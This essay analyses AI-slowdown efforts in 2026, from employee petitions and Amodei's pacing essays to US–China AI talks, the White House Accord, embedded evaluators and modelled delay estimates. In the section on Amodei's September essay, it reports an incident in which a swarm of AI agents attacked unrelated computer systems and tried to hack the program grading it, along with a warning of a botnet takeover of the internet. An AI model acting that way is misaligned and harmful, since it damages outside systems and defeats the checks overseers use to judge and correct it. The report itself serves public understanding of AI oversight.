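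Monitoring and safeguards increased. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and in November Britain founded an institute to test frontier models. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the warnings. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

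In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bengio signed again, along with people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. No government adopted the ban. That same year, some politicians in Washington tried to block state regulation of AI without putting federal rules in its place. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei recalls publicly fighting that attempt.

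The idea of a ban survived, though, and by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

### What the employees asked for

The 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for much less than the signers of 2023. They asked only that the US government back international work on the tools and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society might need the option to buy time, and they wanted these tools and rules developed before anyone decided whether to slow down.

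But the signers of the 2026 statement had far more power over AI. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. Some wrote in personal comments that they wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, but that no one was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

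Schulman's reason is a good one if the companies are in an assurance game. An executive who privately fears a disaster, but assumes that rivals do not, will race. That assumption is harder to keep once the rivals' chief scientists have signed the same statement. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that it might be good to start with domestic regulation, although the employees had called for an international effort.

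### Amodei's September essay

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI to join Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed a few days later, on September 12.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the program grading it. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six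 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan had three steps, which he said people need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
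2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also set a limit on the second step, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China.

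The other company heads responded within nine hours. Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes his AI business, wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed about pacing frontier AI development. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work. The Business Times reported the next morning, in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), that it was unclear how far any of them would go in imposing limits.

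In an interview released that day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This went beyond voicing agreement, since OpenAI would forgo a share sale that year that could have raised an enormous amount of money. But staying private does not require OpenAI to develop models more slowly.

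### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Amodei's third step began sooner than one might expect. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because the groups might keep disputes from escalating.

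*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which use almost the same words. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while China's State Council called it AI. The White House promised the next exchange by November, while the State Council said it would be in November. Neither description mentioned slowing AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

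On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue more fully, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

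Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. "Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a shared list of tests to a real limit, and one report from a financial news site is weak evidence that either government has committed to anything. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue session that both governments had promised for November.

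*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug between the two leaders, but also unresolved disputes over AI chips. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new limits among the possible strains on the truce. These limits may well slow Chinese AI more than anything in the dialogue will. But slowing a rival is part of competing with it, and is not evidence that the American government would restrain its own companies.

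An emergency channel can still be worth having. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the ban on most nuclear tests that August. The hotline did not cause the test ban, but governments that have started talking about accidents may find it easier to talk about limits.

### The White House Accord and outside evaluators

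While the September essay was in the news, Trump said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns about AI. Just over two weeks later, on September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. In early December it was too early to judge whether the companies would comply or how demanding the standards would be. The deadlines concern how companies supervise themselves, and a company could meet all of them while developing models as fast as before.

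Outside evaluators were already at work by then. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had much the same access as its employees. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

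Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, which overstates their power. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no state authority, so it can publish a problem but cannot order a company to fix it. Still, Amodei is probably right that this arrangement is the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. METR now works with the two companies that most fear being overtaken by each other. If they ever adopt a common limit, METR might be able to tell whether both are keeping it.

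### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

Amodei had earlier asked companies to coordinate. In his second essay, published on November 30, he called for a law and outlined five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole.

Lifland quotes much of the detail. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they licensed, would test the models. The government could block a model's release, or even its internal use by the company, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency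 could extend the wait substantially.

No such federal law exists. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states have so far led AI regulation, and that calls for new restrictions are growing ahead of an expected shift in the balance of power in Washington.

Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It delayed pre-training by six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic will also apply its experimental 14-day wait to each new model that advances the frontier. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the pre-training delay says the company is moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to alignment and safety.

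### How much delay this adds up to

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what such measures would do. The last two rows use different milestones, "dangerous capabilities" and "full automation of AI research", so their figures are not strictly comparable.

| Measure | Median delay | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after each improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all office work |
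| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | About 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| One six-week delay in pre-training | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | |

These figures are all medians with wide uncertainty, and for each measure many of the model's runs give a much longer or shorter delay. Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. He also calls the assumptions behind the first row generous, because companies might apply a waiting period only to large improvements. The AI Futures Project wants a full pause, which may incline it to find smaller measures inadequate, although Lifland praises the 14-day wait as more than negligible.

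Surprisingly, the six-week delay matters less than the two-week wait. The delay sets Anthropic back by only two or three days, or 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, because its other research continues in the meantime. The waiting period applies to every new model, and each time it keeps the model out of the research that would produce the next one. A modest recurring rule therefore seems to slow AI down more than a single long postponement.

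Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the waiting period he wants Congress to impose would add about two months before AI research is fully automated, and the pre-training delay would add less than 1 percent of a year. Most of the rest would have to come from his fifth principle, pacing the frontier as a whole, which is the principle that depends most on other companies and the government.

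### Whether commercial motives explain it

In September, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down before the government required it. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape the rules in its own favor, or an election-season trick. Berkowitz similarly suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to act on AI.

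This explains the September statements rather well, since the other company heads gave up almost nothing by agreeing with Amodei, but it explains his legislative proposals less well. He wants a federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. A company looking for a convenient rule would want the opposite on both points. Costly audits could still help Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors, so the proposals do not rule out self-interest.

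Anthropic's November steps also partly met Sacks's challenge. Lotz notes that the essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because the company may have waited until it had the investors' money, but a newly listed company also has more to lose by announcing a delay.

Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raises a more specific suspicion, asking whether the delay is "safety-washing". Anthropic may have finished pre-training one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would raise the same puzzle as OpenAI's quiet months in 2023. Another commenter replies that faking a delay so publicly would be egregious enough for an employee to expose it. The evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to answer the question with better evidence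 than either commenter has.

Mowshowitz's criticism would hold even if Anthropic were completely sincere. He says that the company is racing toward superintelligence in order to lead a race toward better safety practices, and that it draws others into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers its practices woefully inadequate for what it is building. He is more generous about its motives, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes does not.

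A delay is real even if the motives behind it are mixed, but it may not last as long, because a company that slows down to head off a crackdown can speed up again once Congress loses interest.

### Unable or unwilling

Anthropic's inaction does not always prove that competition left it no choice. Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so he might well decline to stop the whole American AI industry even if he had the power.

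The waiting periods roughly separate what Amodei cannot do from what he does not want to do. He thinks every company should wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic, acting on its own, is waiting 14. Competition probably explains much of the 46-to-76-day difference, though some of it may reflect caution about an untested method. He does not want a halt, which would go much further than a 90-day wait. But rivalry partly shapes that preference too, since one of his reasons is fear of who would build AI instead.

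RogerDearnaley, also commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates how someone can recognize a grave danger and go on building. Suppose a developer sees an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If stopping hands the lead to the rival, stopping raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 percent. RogerDearnaley's figures are a guess at how Amodei thinks, and another commenter suspects that Amodei puts the risk under his own leadership far lower. Either way, the developer keeps building because it believes that is the best response to the threat.

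That is a problem for the third step of the argument from human control, which treats seeing a threat as a reason to remove it. If each developer thinks the others are the greater danger, more fear of AI can make each of them more determined to build it first. The same applies to governments. Trump saw restraint as a risk, since his stated reason for resisting guardrails was American leadership.

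### Whether this counts as acting

| Response in 2026 | Kind | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' request, July | Statement | None directly |
| Support from company heads, September | Statement | None directly |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Monitoring | Agreed, but with few public details |
| White House Accord, September | Monitoring and safeguard | First deadlines still to come |
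| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, October and November | Monitoring | Access granted |
| Anthropic's delayed pre-training, November | Safeguard and slowing | A few days, by the AI Futures Project's estimate |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Slowing | About two weeks, if the company keeps it up |

An optimist can point to how quickly these responses followed one another. In 2023 no frontier company would pause. In 2026 four company heads gave their support about two months after the employees' request, and a first, small delay followed less than three months later. OpenAI took in evaluators a month after Anthropic did, which is how Amodei says good practices should spread. The American government has shown it can act much faster, as when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June. The incident that alarmed Amodei hurt nobody, so people can evidently learn something from a warning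 without first suffering a catastrophe.

On the pace of AI, though, the pessimistic reading fits the evidence better so far. Three and a half years after Altman, Amodei and Hassabis agreed that AI might cause human extinction, the only voluntary slowing in the table comes from one company and is estimated at days or weeks. Frontier AI development sped up over the same period, and no government in the table has committed to slowing its own developers. Recognizing the risk has mainly led people to watch AI development more closely, and the clearest slowing came when the company had relatively little to lose by it. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic was able to delay partly because the crackdown on distillation was setting Chinese developers back.

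Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. If the White House keeps to its schedule, the first minimum standards for companies' internal controls will arrive about six weeks before that period begins, and they will still be voluntary. The strongest argument for patience is that three months is a short time to pass a law or negotiate with China. That argument might be convincing if the danger were decades away.
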